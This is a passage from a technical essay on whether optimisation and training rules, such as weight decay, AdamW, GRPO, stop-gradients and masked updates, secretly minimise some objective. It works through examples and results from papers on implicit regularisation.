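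The theorem gives little information about the path the weights take during training. The loss can rise and fall, and the quantity that decreases steadily inside the permitted region depends on the running average of gradients as well as on the weights. Real runs also end after finitely many steps. Under the sign rule, a weight that starts at zero and whose gradient always has the same sign needs 1/(ηλ) steps to reach 63 per cent of its cap, or about 33,000 steps for η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. A shorter run may end with most weights far below the cap, even though decay has slowed their growth throughout.

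### What "secretly" can mean

People often describe results like these by saying that an optimiser secretly minimises something else. The description covers claims of very different strength.

| Training rule | Objective | What the objective reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with weight decay | L + ½λ‖θ‖² | Every step, exactly |
| Gradient descent with small steps | L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² | The path, approximately |
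| Minibatch training with small steps | L plus the batch penalty | The average path over batch orders, approximately |
| Gradient descent at the edge of stability | L with sharpness at most 2/η | The smoothed path, in experiments and a formal limit |
| Muon with decoupled decay | L with spectral norm at most 1/λ | The points approached in an endless run with shrinking steps |
| AdamW | L with largest weight at most 1/λ | The final point, if the run converges |

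Only the result in the first row justifies replacing the path rule with a loss and expecting an identical run. In the next three rows, the replacement gives a similar run under a limited range of conditions. For Muon and AdamW, the constrained problem identifies where training could converge, but a different algorithm for the same problem might follow a different path and converge elsewhere. These last results may still be the most useful to a designer, because they show that λ sets an explicit maximum as well as a rate of shrinkage.

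### Decay without the extra objective

*Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) starts from the same analysis and treats the hidden objective as a defect. Its rule applies decay to a weight only when the optimiser's step moves that weight towards zero. In the example with the loss ½(x − 3)² and λ = 0.4, the sign rule pushes x upwards from 0, so no decay applies and x reaches 3, whereas ordinary decoupled decay would stop it at 2.5. If x overshoots 3, the optimiser and the decay both push it back.

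When a loss has many minima, the rule still affects which one the run reaches. For example, the minima of the loss ½(a + b − 2)² form a line, and a run that starts at (3, −1) crosses it back and forth while sliding along it to (2, 0). Just above the line, gradient descent lowers both parameters, so decay shrinks a. Just below it, gradient descent raises both, so decay moves b towards zero. From (2, 0), no move along the line can shrink one parameter without enlarging the other. *Cautious Weight Decay* describes its method as a search for such points among those where the original loss is flat.

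A run that starts at (1.5, 0.5) is already at such a point and stays there. A small squared penalty would instead pull both runs close to (1, 1). The cautious rule therefore keeps the minima of the original loss and a preference for small weights, but which of the many acceptable points a run reaches depends on its path. In tests on language models and image classifiers, the rule gave lower final losses and higher accuracy than standard decay, so the benefits of weight decay do not seem to require changing the objective as standard decay does.

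## Update rules with no objective behind them

Most of the path rules so far followed some objective, at least approximately. For other rules, there is no such objective, and a test from calculus can show this without a search through candidate objectives.

### The symmetry test

Suppose a rule subtracts ηF(θ) from the parameters θ at each step, where F(θ) is a vector with one component per parameter. For gradient descent, F is ∇L. Another rule is gradient descent only if the components of its F are the partial derivatives of a single function, called a potential.

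If a smooth potential exists for two parameters x and y, differentiating it by x and then by y gives the same result as the reverse order. The derivative of F₁ with respect to y must therefore equal the derivative of F₂ with respect to x. With more parameters, this must hold for every pair, so the matrix of derivatives of F must be symmetric. Nota and Thomas (2020) explain in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that asymmetry at a single point rules out a potential in any region around that point.

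A symmetric Jacobian guarantees that a field has a potential only if the region has no holes. For example, the field (−y, x)/(x² + y²) has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere except at the origin, where the field is undefined. If the field were the gradient of a function, integrating it once around the origin would give zero, because the function would return to its starting value. The integral is 2π, so the field has no potential. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) states the no-holes condition when applying the symmetry test.

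A rule with only one parameter has no pairs to compare, so any continuous one passes.

### Masking as a game

Suppose a masking rule updates x using only the loss f = ½x² + xy and updates y using only the loss g = ½y² − xy. The resulting field is (x + y, y − x). The derivative of the first component with respect to y is 1, and the derivative of the second with respect to x is −1. These would be equal if the field were a gradient, but they differ at every point, so this rule is not gradient descent on any function, even in a small region.

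The update rule describes a game in which two players each control one parameter and have separate losses, f and g. The first player's loss favors negative values of xy, while the second's favors positive values. With very small steps, a run from (1, 0) spirals into the origin. The sum f + g is ½(x² + y²), so gradient flow on the sum reaches the same endpoint in a straight line.

A small change to the game makes the endpoints differ too. If ½(x − 1)² replaces ½x² in f, the masked run settles at (½, ½), where neither player can improve alone, while the sum of the losses has its minimum at (1, 0). Reweighting the losses doesn't remove this difference, because the slopes of αf + βg at (½, ½) are −β/2 in x and α/2 in y, which are both zero only if both weights are zero.

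A masked rule of this kind has a potential only if f − g is a function of x plus a function of y. Suppose that in gradient routing, stories about forests train only the designated neurons, while all other stories train the whole network. The rule then has a potential only if the loss on forest stories is a function of the designated neurons' parameters plus a function of the remaining parameters. This is implausible because the effect of one parameter in a network usually depends on the values of others.

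Some masks fail the test for less important reasons. Halving the learning rate of y on a single loss makes the matrix asymmetric whenever x and y interact, but rescaling y restores the symmetry. Freezing y also fails the test over the whole plane, but the run can then move only along a line of constant y, where it is ordinary gradient descent on the loss.

### The usual policy gradient

Policy gradient methods train an agent by making actions more likely when good rewards follow them. Their stated objective usually multiplies the reward at time t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. The gradient of this objective uses the discount twice, once to value the rewards that follow an action and once as an outer factor γᵗ that gives later decisions less weight. Many implementations leave out the outer factor.

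Nota and Thomas asked whether the resulting update is the gradient of some other objective and proved that in general it isn't. Their counterexample works like the earlier agent that earns 1 for passing two doors in turn. Separate parameters set p₁ and p₂, the probabilities of passing each door. With a dash for the derivative of each probability, the usual update adds

(γ p₁′p₂, p₁p₂′)

to the parameters. The two cross-derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which are equal only if γ = 1.

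For γ above zero, this failure is the less important kind. The update is the gradient of p₁p₂ with a lower learning rate for the first door, so it still makes the reward more likely. In general, the update is a sum of the slopes of each state's value, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state. The sum would be a gradient if the weights were fixed, but they change as the policy changes.

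In a second example, γ is 0 and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing one particular action, which is the same in every state. In the first state this action earns 2 more than the alternative. In the second it earns 4 less at once but leads to a total that is 196 higher. The discounted objective favours the action because it counts only the first reward, and the undiscounted total favours it too. But the usual update gives full weight to the immediate rewards in both states, and the loss of 4 outweighs the gain of 2. The update therefore lowers p towards 0, which is the worst policy by either measure.

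Because this example has only one parameter, its update does have a potential, −2p, but that potential is the wrong objective. The example also needs a very small discount factor. If γ were above 0.01, the delayed reward would outweigh the immediate loss and the same update would lead to the best policy.

Nota and Thomas reviewed eight well-known algorithms and found that every implementation omitted the outer factor, but only one of the eight papers acknowledged it. The full algorithms also differ in other ways, such as how they sample data, so the proof covers one component of them, not every complete update.

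### Stop-gradients

A stop-gradient is an instruction in training code to treat part of a formula as a constant when computing gradients. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, define it by writing the loss with two copies of the parameters. The code differentiates with respect to the first copy only, then sets the two equal. The resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective, and they warn that such updates could cycle forever.

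Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to predict future rewards, uses this device. Suppose an agent in state A moves with equal probability to B, which pays 1, or to C, which pays nothing. The correct predictions are a = ½, b = 1 and c = 0. The algorithm moves a towards the prediction for whichever state comes next and treats that prediction as a constant. Its average update field is

(a − ½(b + c), ½(b − 1), ½c)

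The first component of the update depends on b, but the second doesn't depend on a, so the update isn't the gradient of any function. The run still settles at the correct predictions.

Removing the stop-gradient turns the rule into true gradient descent on ¼[(a − b)² + (a − c)² + (b − 1)² + c²]. That loss has its minimum at a = ½, b = ¾ and c = ¼, which is wrong for both B and C, so the original rule works better here despite having no objective. The loss gives the wrong values because it penalises any difference between a state's value and those of its successors, even when the difference comes from real randomness.

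Shen and colleagues find the same pattern in flow maps, networks that generate images in a few large steps by learning where many small steps would lead. In one method, MeanFlow, the update with the stop-gradient is zero only at the correct map, and removing the stop-gradient makes the update nonzero there. They also prove that several such methods converge to the correct map, exponentially fast under standard assumptions, even though their updates are not gradients. The proofs assume the network can become any function, so they don't guarantee convergence for a network whose parameters affect many outputs at once.

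### Reward scaling and division by length

Whether a policy update has an objective can depend on small details of how it weights each answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training language models on questions with checkable answers, samples several answers per question. It weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that the resulting update is the gradient of an objective when rewards are 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

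Let p be the model's probability of answering a question correctly. With many samples, the average GRPO update for that question is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The factor in front of ∇p is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, so the update is the gradient of that function. With a finite number of samples, the function differs slightly but still depends only on p. Other algorithms that weight right and wrong answers differently also maximise some function of p, averaged over the questions.

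| Algorithm | What it maximises for each question | Weight on ∇p at p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training on correct samples only | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

A model able to answer every question would have p = 1 at the optimum in every row. The choice matters when improving on one question makes the model worse at another.

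The argument works because each answer's weight depends only on whether it is right and how many of the others are. The average update is then some function of the success rate p times ∇p, which is always a gradient. Dividing each answer's contribution by its length makes the update depend on a second quantity, the average inverse length. Schwab analyses updates that subtract the overall success rate from each reward and then divide by length. The average update is then a gradient only if the gradients of the success rate and the average inverse length point along the same line everywhere.

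In his example, a model fails with probability 0.1 after 100 steps, succeeds with probability 0.1 after one step, and succeeds with probability 0.8 after 100 steps. The short success has 100 times the weight of the long one, so the update makes the short success more likely, largely at the expense of the long success, and the total probability of success falls. With these probabilities, this happens only if the long outcomes take more than about 33 times as many steps as the short one.

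Subtracting an average that weights each reward by inverse length instead restores an objective, because the update then points along the gradient of that weighted success rate. Its size differs from the gradient's, so the update can still fail the symmetry test, but with small steps it follows the same curve as gradient flow at a different speed. However, a designer might not want to maximise the weighted rate, which differs from the plain success rate.

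Schwab also simulated a longer task in which the agent began with an average reward of 0.855. After 512 attempts, dividing by length had lowered the average by 0.004, while the ordinary update had raised it by 0.021. After 8,192 attempts, the length-normalised runs had reached 0.971 and the ordinary ones 0.955, so an update without a potential can lower the reward at first and still end with a higher one.

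### Training on A and then on B

Even when every step follows the gradient of some loss, a sequence of steps on different losses may not follow the gradient of any one loss. Take one step on loss A and then one on loss B. The second gradient is slightly different because the first step has moved the parameters. If g and H are the gradient and matrix of second derivatives of each loss, then to leading order

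(A then B) − (B then A) = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket, or commutator, of the two updates.

For the two batches in the previous section, 1.5(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², the Lie bracket of the gradients equals −6. With η = 0.1, one pass in each order from the same starting point gives results 0.06 apart. Over many passes, the difference grows until the two orders settle at 0.459 and 0.622. Because x is a single parameter, each fixed order still has its own potential.

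With two parameters, the bracket may have no potential. For example, if A is ½x² and B is ½(x + y)², the bracket is (−y, x), which circles the origin. Its cross-derivatives, −1 and 1, are unequal, so no potential exists. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, a step on A and then one on B leads to (0.81, −0.09), while the reverse order leads to (0.81, −0.10).

Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*, derives the smooth flow that best follows one step on each of two losses. It consists of gradient flow on a modified loss,

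L₁ + L₂ + (η/4)‖∇L₁‖² + (η/4)‖∇L₂‖²

plus η/2 times the bracket. The modified loss is the same for either order, while the bracket changes sign when the order is reversed. Averaging over random orders, as the earlier minibatch analysis did, removes the bracket. A designer who deliberately trains on one kind of data before another keeps it.

Dherin conjectured that the bracket is linked to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages performance on an old one. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested this on small image-classification tasks. He measured the bracket's size during roughly the first 5 per cent of training on the second task, using a stored summary of the first task instead of its data. He then scored how well these measurements ranked the runs by their eventual forgetting, with 1 being a perfect ranking.

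When forgetting was slow and the network had learned the first task well, the bracket scored 0.81, 0.70 and 0.76 on three datasets, while the elastic weight consolidation penalty scored 0.58, 0.33 and 0.35. When forgetting was fast, the stored summary soon went out of date, and the penalty did as well as the bracket or better. The bracket was useless, scoring −0.12, when forgetting was slow but the network had only half learned the first task. So a formula for two small steps can be informative about hundreds of steps, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

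*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (Rosca and Deisenroth, 2023) shows how to write a modified loss for a particular order after all. The term H_B g_A is not a gradient in general, because both factors change with the parameters. If g_A is held fixed at its value from the start of the current steps, the term becomes the gradient of the dot product g_B·g_A. The paper uses the same method for two-player games, where the interaction between the players' updates can also prevent a modified loss from existing. But the resulting losses depend on the parameters at the start of the current steps, so they change throughout the run, as the clipped loss in reinforcement learning does.

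### Limits on direction that do not limit position

Some update rules forbid movement in certain directions instead of mixing losses. Gradient surgery, for example, keeps the parameters on a surface where the protected loss is constant. If the blocked direction doesn't come from a loss, there may be no surface that confines them.

With three parameters x, y and z, suppose every move must be perpendicular to (−y, x, 1). A small move must then satisfy

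dz = y dx − x dy

At each point the permitted moves form a flat plane, so the rule removes one of three directions. Now start at (0, 0, 0) and trace a square with sides of length 1 in x and y:

1. Increase x from 0 to 1. Since y is 0, z stays at 0.
2. Increase y from 0 to 1. Since x is 1, z falls to −1.
3. Decrease x from 1 to 0. Since y is 1, z falls to −2.
4. Decrease y from 1 to 0. Since x is 0, z stays at −2.

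The run has returned to its original x and y but is 2 lower in z, although it never made a forbidden move. Going round in the other direction raises z by 2, and squares of other sizes can change z by any other amount. The run can therefore reach any point without breaking the rule. Similarly, a car can't slide sideways but can still reach any parking space by manoeuvring.

We can check this without tracing a loop by computing a Lie bracket. According to Frobenius's theorem, a limit on directions confines the parameters to surfaces exactly when the bracket of any two permitted fields is also permitted. Mathematicians call such a limit integrable. Here, (1, 0, y) and (0, 1, −x) are permitted, but their bracket, (0, 0, −2), is not, so the limit is not integrable.

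A non-integrable constraint still affects training. Suppose the loss is ½(z − 1)² and each update removes the forbidden part of the gradient. A run that starts at (0, 0, 0) never moves, because the whole gradient points in the forbidden direction. A run that starts at (0.1, 0, 0) and takes very small steps climbs a helix of about 16 turns to z = 1, where the loss is zero. The first run stays at a loss of ½ even though permitted moves could reduce the loss to zero. A constraint on position can't explain this, because the rule doesn't exclude any positions.

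### Descent in a changed geometry

A defender of the first view can reply that the symmetry test assumes a particular metric, which is a rule for measuring the length of small steps and may vary from place to place. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a mountaineer who plans the steepest route on a distorted map and gets a different route than an accurate map would give. In a metric given by the matrix G, steepest descent subtracts G⁻¹∇L instead of ∇L.

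This freedom covers many rules. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) prove in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that if a continuous-time flow steadily lowers some function E until it stops, then away from the stopping points it is exactly steepest descent on E under some metric. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) extend the idea in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* to learning rules with finite or random steps, provided that the rules improve some measure of performance over a given period.

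The spiral from the masking game qualifies because it steadily lowers ½(x² + y²). At (1, 0), the ordinary gradient of this function is (1, 0) and the update field is (1, −1). The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) maps the gradient to the field. At (0, 1), the gradient is (0, 1) and the field is (1, 1), and the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) maps one to the other. Choosing a matrix this way at every point gives a metric in which the spiral is the path of steepest descent.

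Such a matrix exists at a point whenever the update field makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the gradient of E, which is the same as the condition that E falls. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, describe constructing the metric near such a point as straightforward, and then join the local pieces together. The theorem therefore restates "E always falls" in terms of gradients, without adding a further fact about the run.

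The reply does not cover a masking game with only the interaction terms, f = xy and g = −xy. Its flow circles the origin forever, and no function can fall steadily along a path that returns to its start. The reply also excludes stopping points, and the full masking game spirals into one, the point where training ends. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proves that if E is twice differentiable, no continuous metric can include a point that a flow like this spirals into.

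How much the metric can vary matters more to a designer. In the matrix for (1, 0), any number above 1 could replace the 2. The function isn't unique either, since the same spiral also steadily lowers ½(x² + 2y²). With a million parameters, an update has a million numbers, while a metric has about 500 billion free entries at every point. Surace and colleagues conclude that calling a process gradient descent predicts little about its path unless something else constrains the metric.

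Sometimes a designer can write down the metric before training. Separate learning rates for each parameter define one such metric, and with a metric of this kind the two-door policy update is ordinary ascent on the chance of reward. The first view has a point in these cases, because the function and the metric together predict the run. For the spiral, knowing that ½(x² + y²) always falls is enough to predict the endpoint, but predicting the turning also requires the metric, which could only be constructed from the update rule. In the altered game, which ends at (½, ½), even the function is hard to know in advance. Any function that falls steadily along every run must have its minimum at (½, ½), so a designer would have to solve the game before writing down its objective.

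## Why no fixed function may explain which solution training picks

The update rules in the previous section had no objective because they did not follow the gradient of any function. Plain gradient flow follows the gradient of the loss, but the loss may not determine where the flow ends. When many parameter settings bring the loss to zero, researchers call training's tendency to reach some of them rather than others implicit regularisation. Many have looked for a fixed function R of the parameters that, among these settings, is always smallest at the one gradient flow reaches. Such a function would give plain training a second objective.

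### Where the search succeeded

The distance from the starting point works as R in linear regression because the gradient is always perpendicular to the set of solutions. For example, the loss ½(a + b − 2)² is zero on the line a + b = 2 and its gradient is parallel to (1, 1), so training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the nearest point on the line. With more training examples, the gradient is a sum of multiples of the input vectors, which is also perpendicular to the set of solutions.

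Vardi and Shamir extend the proof to a single neuron that outputs σ(w·x), where w·x is a weighted sum of the entries of the input x and σ is an activation function. If σ is strictly increasing, only one value of w·x makes the output equal the target y, so the solutions form the same kind of flat set as in linear regression. The gradient is still a sum of multiples of the training inputs, because σ changes only the size of each multiple. So if the run reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution nearest to its start.

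For linear classifiers, R is again the length of the weights, because training approaches the widest-margin direction, and the shortest weights that achieve a given margin point in that direction.

Other models have a different R. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) studies networks that compute each weight of a linear model from separate trained parameters. R has an exact formula there too, and ranges from the sum of the weights' absolute values to the sum of their squares, depending on the scale of the initial parameters. Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, cite a general result that covers every "commuting" parametrisation, in which small moves along the gradients of different weights lead to the same place in either order. But according to *Compressive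 Sensing* (2026), an overview of such results, a simple minimisation problem is unlikely to describe implicit regularisation in every case.

### One neuron and three examples

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common kind of neuron, outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. An example with a target of zero therefore requires only that the sum be zero or less. Vardi and Shamir train one such neuron, with three weights that start at zero, on this dataset:

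| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The first two examples require w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The third requires w₂ + w₃ ≤ 0 if γ is positive and nothing if γ is zero. So for any γ, every point (5, −1, w₃) with w₃ ≤ 0 fits the data, and the shortest solution is (5, −1, 0). Gradient flow ends there when γ = 0, but w₃ ends at about −0.04 when γ = 1, −0.11 when γ = 2 and −0.21 when γ = 5.

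The difference arises early in the run:

1. At the start, the first two examples push the weights in the direction (120, 20, 0), so w₂ rises even though it must eventually fall to −1.
2. A positive w₂ makes the neuron respond to the third example, whose target is zero. Training corrects this error by pushing w₂ and w₃ down, more strongly for larger γ.
3. As w₂ falls, w₂ + w₃ reaches zero and the neuron switches off for the third example, which then has no further effect on training.
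4. The first two inputs have zeros in third place, so w₃ stays where it was when the neuron switched off.

The KKT conditions show why the result isn't the shortest solution. The third example's constraint is inactive at the shortest solution, so its multiplier must be zero. But the trained weights still contain a multiple of the third input, left over from when the neuron responded to it.

### Why R must be constant

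Vardi and Shamir use this dataset to prove that any R that explains the outcome for every dataset must be constant except possibly at zero. Gradient flow converges to (5, −1, 0) when γ = 0 and (5, −1, −0.04) when γ = 1. Both points fit both datasets, so if R explains both outcomes, it must have the same value at each point. R also can't be lower anywhere else on the half-line of solutions with w₃ ≤ 0.

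Rotating the inputs rotates the whole run, and multiplying the targets by a constant stretches it. The same conclusion therefore holds at every nonzero point and in every direction perpendicular to it. The rest of the proof has three steps:

1. From two nearby points of equal length, perpendicular moves of equal size can lead to the same third point. R is therefore equal at both, and a chain of such points shows that R depends only on length.
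2. Each perpendicular move makes the weights about 0.003 per cent longer without changing R. Repeating the move gives weights as long as we like with the same R.
3. R can't fall as the length grows, since it is never lower further along a half-line. It also keeps returning to the same value, so it is constant.

The proof works for three or more weights. It assumes the run starts at exactly zero, where a ReLU has a kink, and treats the slope there as positive because otherwise the weights would never move.

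Vardi and Shamir also study a neuron whose output is multiplied by a trained weight v. Gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so a run that starts near zero ends with ‖w‖ close to |v|. R can express this balance, but it must be constant over all nonzero balanced parameters. Any R for larger networks with one hidden layer would have to cover this case too, so it couldn't favor small or sparse weights in general. This second result assumes that the drift in the third weight doesn't vanish as the starting value of v shrinks to zero, which Vardi and Shamir support only by experiment.

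### Counterexamples in other models

The argument needs two datasets and two solutions that each fit both datasets, with training picking a different solution for each dataset. Zhang and colleagues call this two-point overlapping and apply it to smooth neurons. They define two senses in which a candidate function, which may also depend on the starting point, can characterise training. In the strong sense, training always ends at the function's unique minimiser among the solutions. In the weak sense, training need only end at one of its minimisers, which is true even of a constant function. Two-point overlapping rules out every strong characterisation, and any function that characterises training weakly must have the same value at both solutions.

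In one of their examples, a neuron outputs a/(1 + e^(−wx)), and training changes both w and a, starting from w = 0.922 and a = 2.868. If the only training example is an input of 1 with a target of 1, the run ends at about w = 0.08 and a = 1.92. With an input of 12.307 and a target of 1.4 instead, it ends at about w = 0.92 and a = 1.40. Both endpoints fit both examples. This activation is strictly increasing, so the earlier proof would apply if training changed only w, but it doesn't apply when training also changes the output weight a.

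Zhang and colleagues also give two recipes for constructing counterexamples. In the first, they choose the starting point, an endpoint and one dataset almost freely, then build an activation function piece by piece so that two runs overlap in the required way. The activation can be increasing and as smooth as desired. Repeating the construction adds more endpoints at which the candidate must take the same value. But with two parameters, this usually gives only a countable set of points, so the result is weaker than the one for the ReLU.

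The second recipe uses several datasets for which runs from the same start reach the same endpoint from different directions. The datasets' solution sets cross there at different angles. A smooth candidate function must have zero slope along each set at that point, so its whole gradient there is zero. This rules out the squared distance from the start, whose gradient is zero only at the start. The recipe works for any differentiable activation function that is positive and has a positive slope.

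The same problem arises even when the loss is convex. Dauber and colleagues compare two convex losses that share a half-line of minima. From (0, 0), gradient descent on the first loss goes straight up to (0, 1). On the second loss it also moves right, and with very small steps it ends at about (0.19, 1). If training always picked the minimum with the lowest R, R would have to be equal at these two points. But a strongly convex R would be lower at the points between them, which are also minima, so training would not have minimised it. By adjusting the second loss, they extend the result to every R that meets their conditions for a reasonable regulariser. They designed these losses for the purpose, whereas the ReLU neuron is a standard model.

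Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, describe a more extreme failure in matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries. The matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), with x unknown, and the model represents it as a product of trained matrices. An earlier conjecture was that gradient flow from small initial weights would minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which would give x = 0.

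Gradient flow from a balanced start never changes the sign of the product's determinant, and the sign is positive for half of random starts. Let δ be the current estimate of the entry that should be zero. If the two entries that should be 1 are correct, the determinant is xδ − 1, which is positive only if x and δ have the same sign and |x| is greater than 1/|δ|. When δ is 0.01, for example, x must be above 100. As the loss approaches zero, so does δ, and |x| and every norm of the matrix grow without limit.

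Meanwhile, the matrix approaches rank 1, which means that its rows become closer to being multiples of each other. Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank may describe the preference better than any norm. Rank is also a function of the solution, so their theorem rules out norms but not every possible R.

### How well the norm still predicts the solution

In the ReLU example with γ = 5, the trained weight vector is less than 0.1 per cent longer than the shortest solution. Vardi and Shamir prove that for any single neuron whose activation function never decreases, a run that reaches zero loss travels at most twice the distance from its start to the nearest solution.

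Because the activation function is nondecreasing, w·x is greater than w\*·x for any solution w\* whenever the output is too large, and less whenever the output is too small. Correcting the error therefore never moves the weights away from w\*, so training ends no farther from w\* than it started. The factor of 2 then follows from the triangle inequality. If the shortest solution is short enough, this bound suffices for standard guarantees of accuracy on new data.

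Two papers from 2026 show that the norm can explain which solution training picks better than this on particular kinds of data. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study one or two ReLU neurons trained on n random d-dimensional inputs. If every dimension has a variance of 1, the distance between the trained weights and the shortest solution is typically of order √(n/d). They prove a lower bound of the same order, so the match is close but not exact. The theorem requires d to be at least a large multiple of n².

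Random inputs with so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so learning one example hardly changes the outputs for the others. In Vardi and Shamir's dataset, by contrast, the first two examples caused the neuron to respond to the third.

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studies wider networks whose weights start near zero, trained on n exactly perpendicular inputs. Earlier work showed that such networks are unlikely to reach the shortest solution unless they have roughly 2ⁿ neurons, which is about 18 billion billion for 64 examples. This is because a neuron that does not respond to an example at the start never learns it, and a random neuron has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of responding to all n. Town and colleagues prove that networks with far fewer neurons reach a solution whose squared length is within a constant factor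 of the minimum.

They also predict the solution without any R. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, training becomes a series of long plateaus separated by jumps, and one new neuron becomes active at each jump. A simple algorithm calculates the order and timing of the jumps from the data and the initial weights, without training the network.

### Letting R depend on the data

An R that depends on the data can still be useful, as the penalty for early-stopped least squares showed, but a designer has to work it out again for each dataset instead of reusing one function. Success on one dataset is no evidence that the approach will work on another unless the same rule produces R in both cases. That rule is then the explanation, and it is useful only if it is simpler than running the training.

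Dauber and colleagues show that R may fail to explain which solution training picks even if it depends on the distribution the examples come from, but not on the particular examples drawn. In their construction, the number of parameters is at least comparable to the number of examples. The examples randomly push different groups of coordinates in one of two directions, and both resulting positions fit equally well. The final parameters therefore depend on a long series of random pushes. A strongly convex R has a single minimum, which cannot match all of the possible outcomes.

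Other functions do little better. For any R, the set of solutions that do at least as well as the trained one on both the loss and R can be very large. For some convex problems, it is large enough that a solution in it could fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new data. R alone therefore cannot explain why the trained model works on new data.

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate R from trained networks instead of deriving it. They choose a family of possible penalties, which may depend on the data, and assume that the final parameters minimise the loss plus one of them. The gradient of that penalty must then cancel the gradient of the loss, so they fit the penalty's coefficients to satisfy this condition. The method recovers the known quadratic penalty for early stopping. They also use it to measure the effect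 of dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training.

A good match between gradients does not show that training with R reproduces the original training, so Rudoler and colleagues also retrain the network with the estimated penalty and compare the results. But their method can't explain why gradient flow reaches one zero-loss solution rather than another. Gradient flow follows the loss gradient exactly, and that gradient is zero at every such solution, so there is no deviation from which to estimate a penalty.

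### Adam and the widest margin

Even in classification, a fixed R may not explain which solution Adam picks. Classification had seemed a safer case because gradient descent favours wide margins there, even in many deep networks. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that Adam's preference for wide margins can depend on how the learning rate changes during training. Suppose the rate is proportional to tᵅ, where t is the training time. If it decays quickly enough, Adam favours the widest margin for a given size of the largest weight. This preference disappears if α is above 1/L − ½ for a network with L layers. A constant learning rate (α = 0) is above that threshold for any network with more than two layers.

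For linear networks with one neuron per layer, Gronich and Vardi prove that any R must then be constant. For wider linear networks, they rule out only convex functions, a class that includes every squared norm. Their proof compares training runs from different starting points, so it does not exclude an R that also depends on the starting point, as Zhang and colleagues allow.

The cause is Adam's running average of squared gradients, which it uses to scale each update. Late in such a run, the gradients shrink faster than the average can decay, so the ratios between different parameters' averages settle at values that depend heavily on large gradients from early in training. Runs with different initial weights therefore end up with different relative learning rates, and their weights can approach different directions even on the same data.

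The analysis leaves out a small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. If training continued forever, this constant would eventually dominate, and Gronich and Vardi expect the ordinary preference for wide margins to return. In their experiments, though, runs with and without the constant had similar margins for most of training.

Each run does maximise its own margin, in which each squared weight has a separate coefficient. Gronich and Vardi tested this on three-layer ReLU networks that sorted 1,024 images of handwritten digits into even and odd. They used the coefficients from one run to measure the margins of that run and four others with different random starts. The run that supplied the coefficients had the widest margin with a constant learning rate, but not with α = −0.7, where the theory predicts the other preference. The coefficients come from the settled averages of squared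 gradients, so a designer would have to train the network before writing down this objective.

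## What a designer must know to state a constraint or a penalty

Ramirez and colleagues hold the third view, that a constraint and a penalty are different instructions even when they lead to the same solution, because a constraint specifies a level and a penalty specifies a rate of exchange. The difference shows up when another part of the problem changes.

### The same limit on a different task

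Minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1 gives x = 1, and so does minimising (x − 3)² + 4x. If the target moves from 3 to 2, the constraint still gives x = 1, but the penalty 4x gives x = 0. Matching the constraint now requires a penalty of 2x.

| Target | Result with x ≤ 1 | Result with the penalty 4x | Coefficient that matches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
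| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

With a target of 5, the old penalty lets x exceed the limit. With a target of 0.5, the limit has no effect, but the penalty still pushes x down. Rescaling the loss causes the same problem, since if (x − 3)² is doubled, the limit still gives x = 1 but the old penalty gives x = 2.

The penalty coefficient that matches a constraint is the Lagrange multiplier, so for a neural network a designer would usually have to solve the constrained problem to find it. There can also be very many unknown coefficients. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models under a limit on every training example, which requires a separate multiplier for each example, whereas a limit on the average requires only one.

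The example assumes that the designer cares about the level of x. A designer who would accept 4 more units of loss to lower x by 1 should also accept x = 0 when the target is 2. For that designer, the coefficient is correct and the limit x ≤ 1 would need revising.

### How many runs it takes to hit a level

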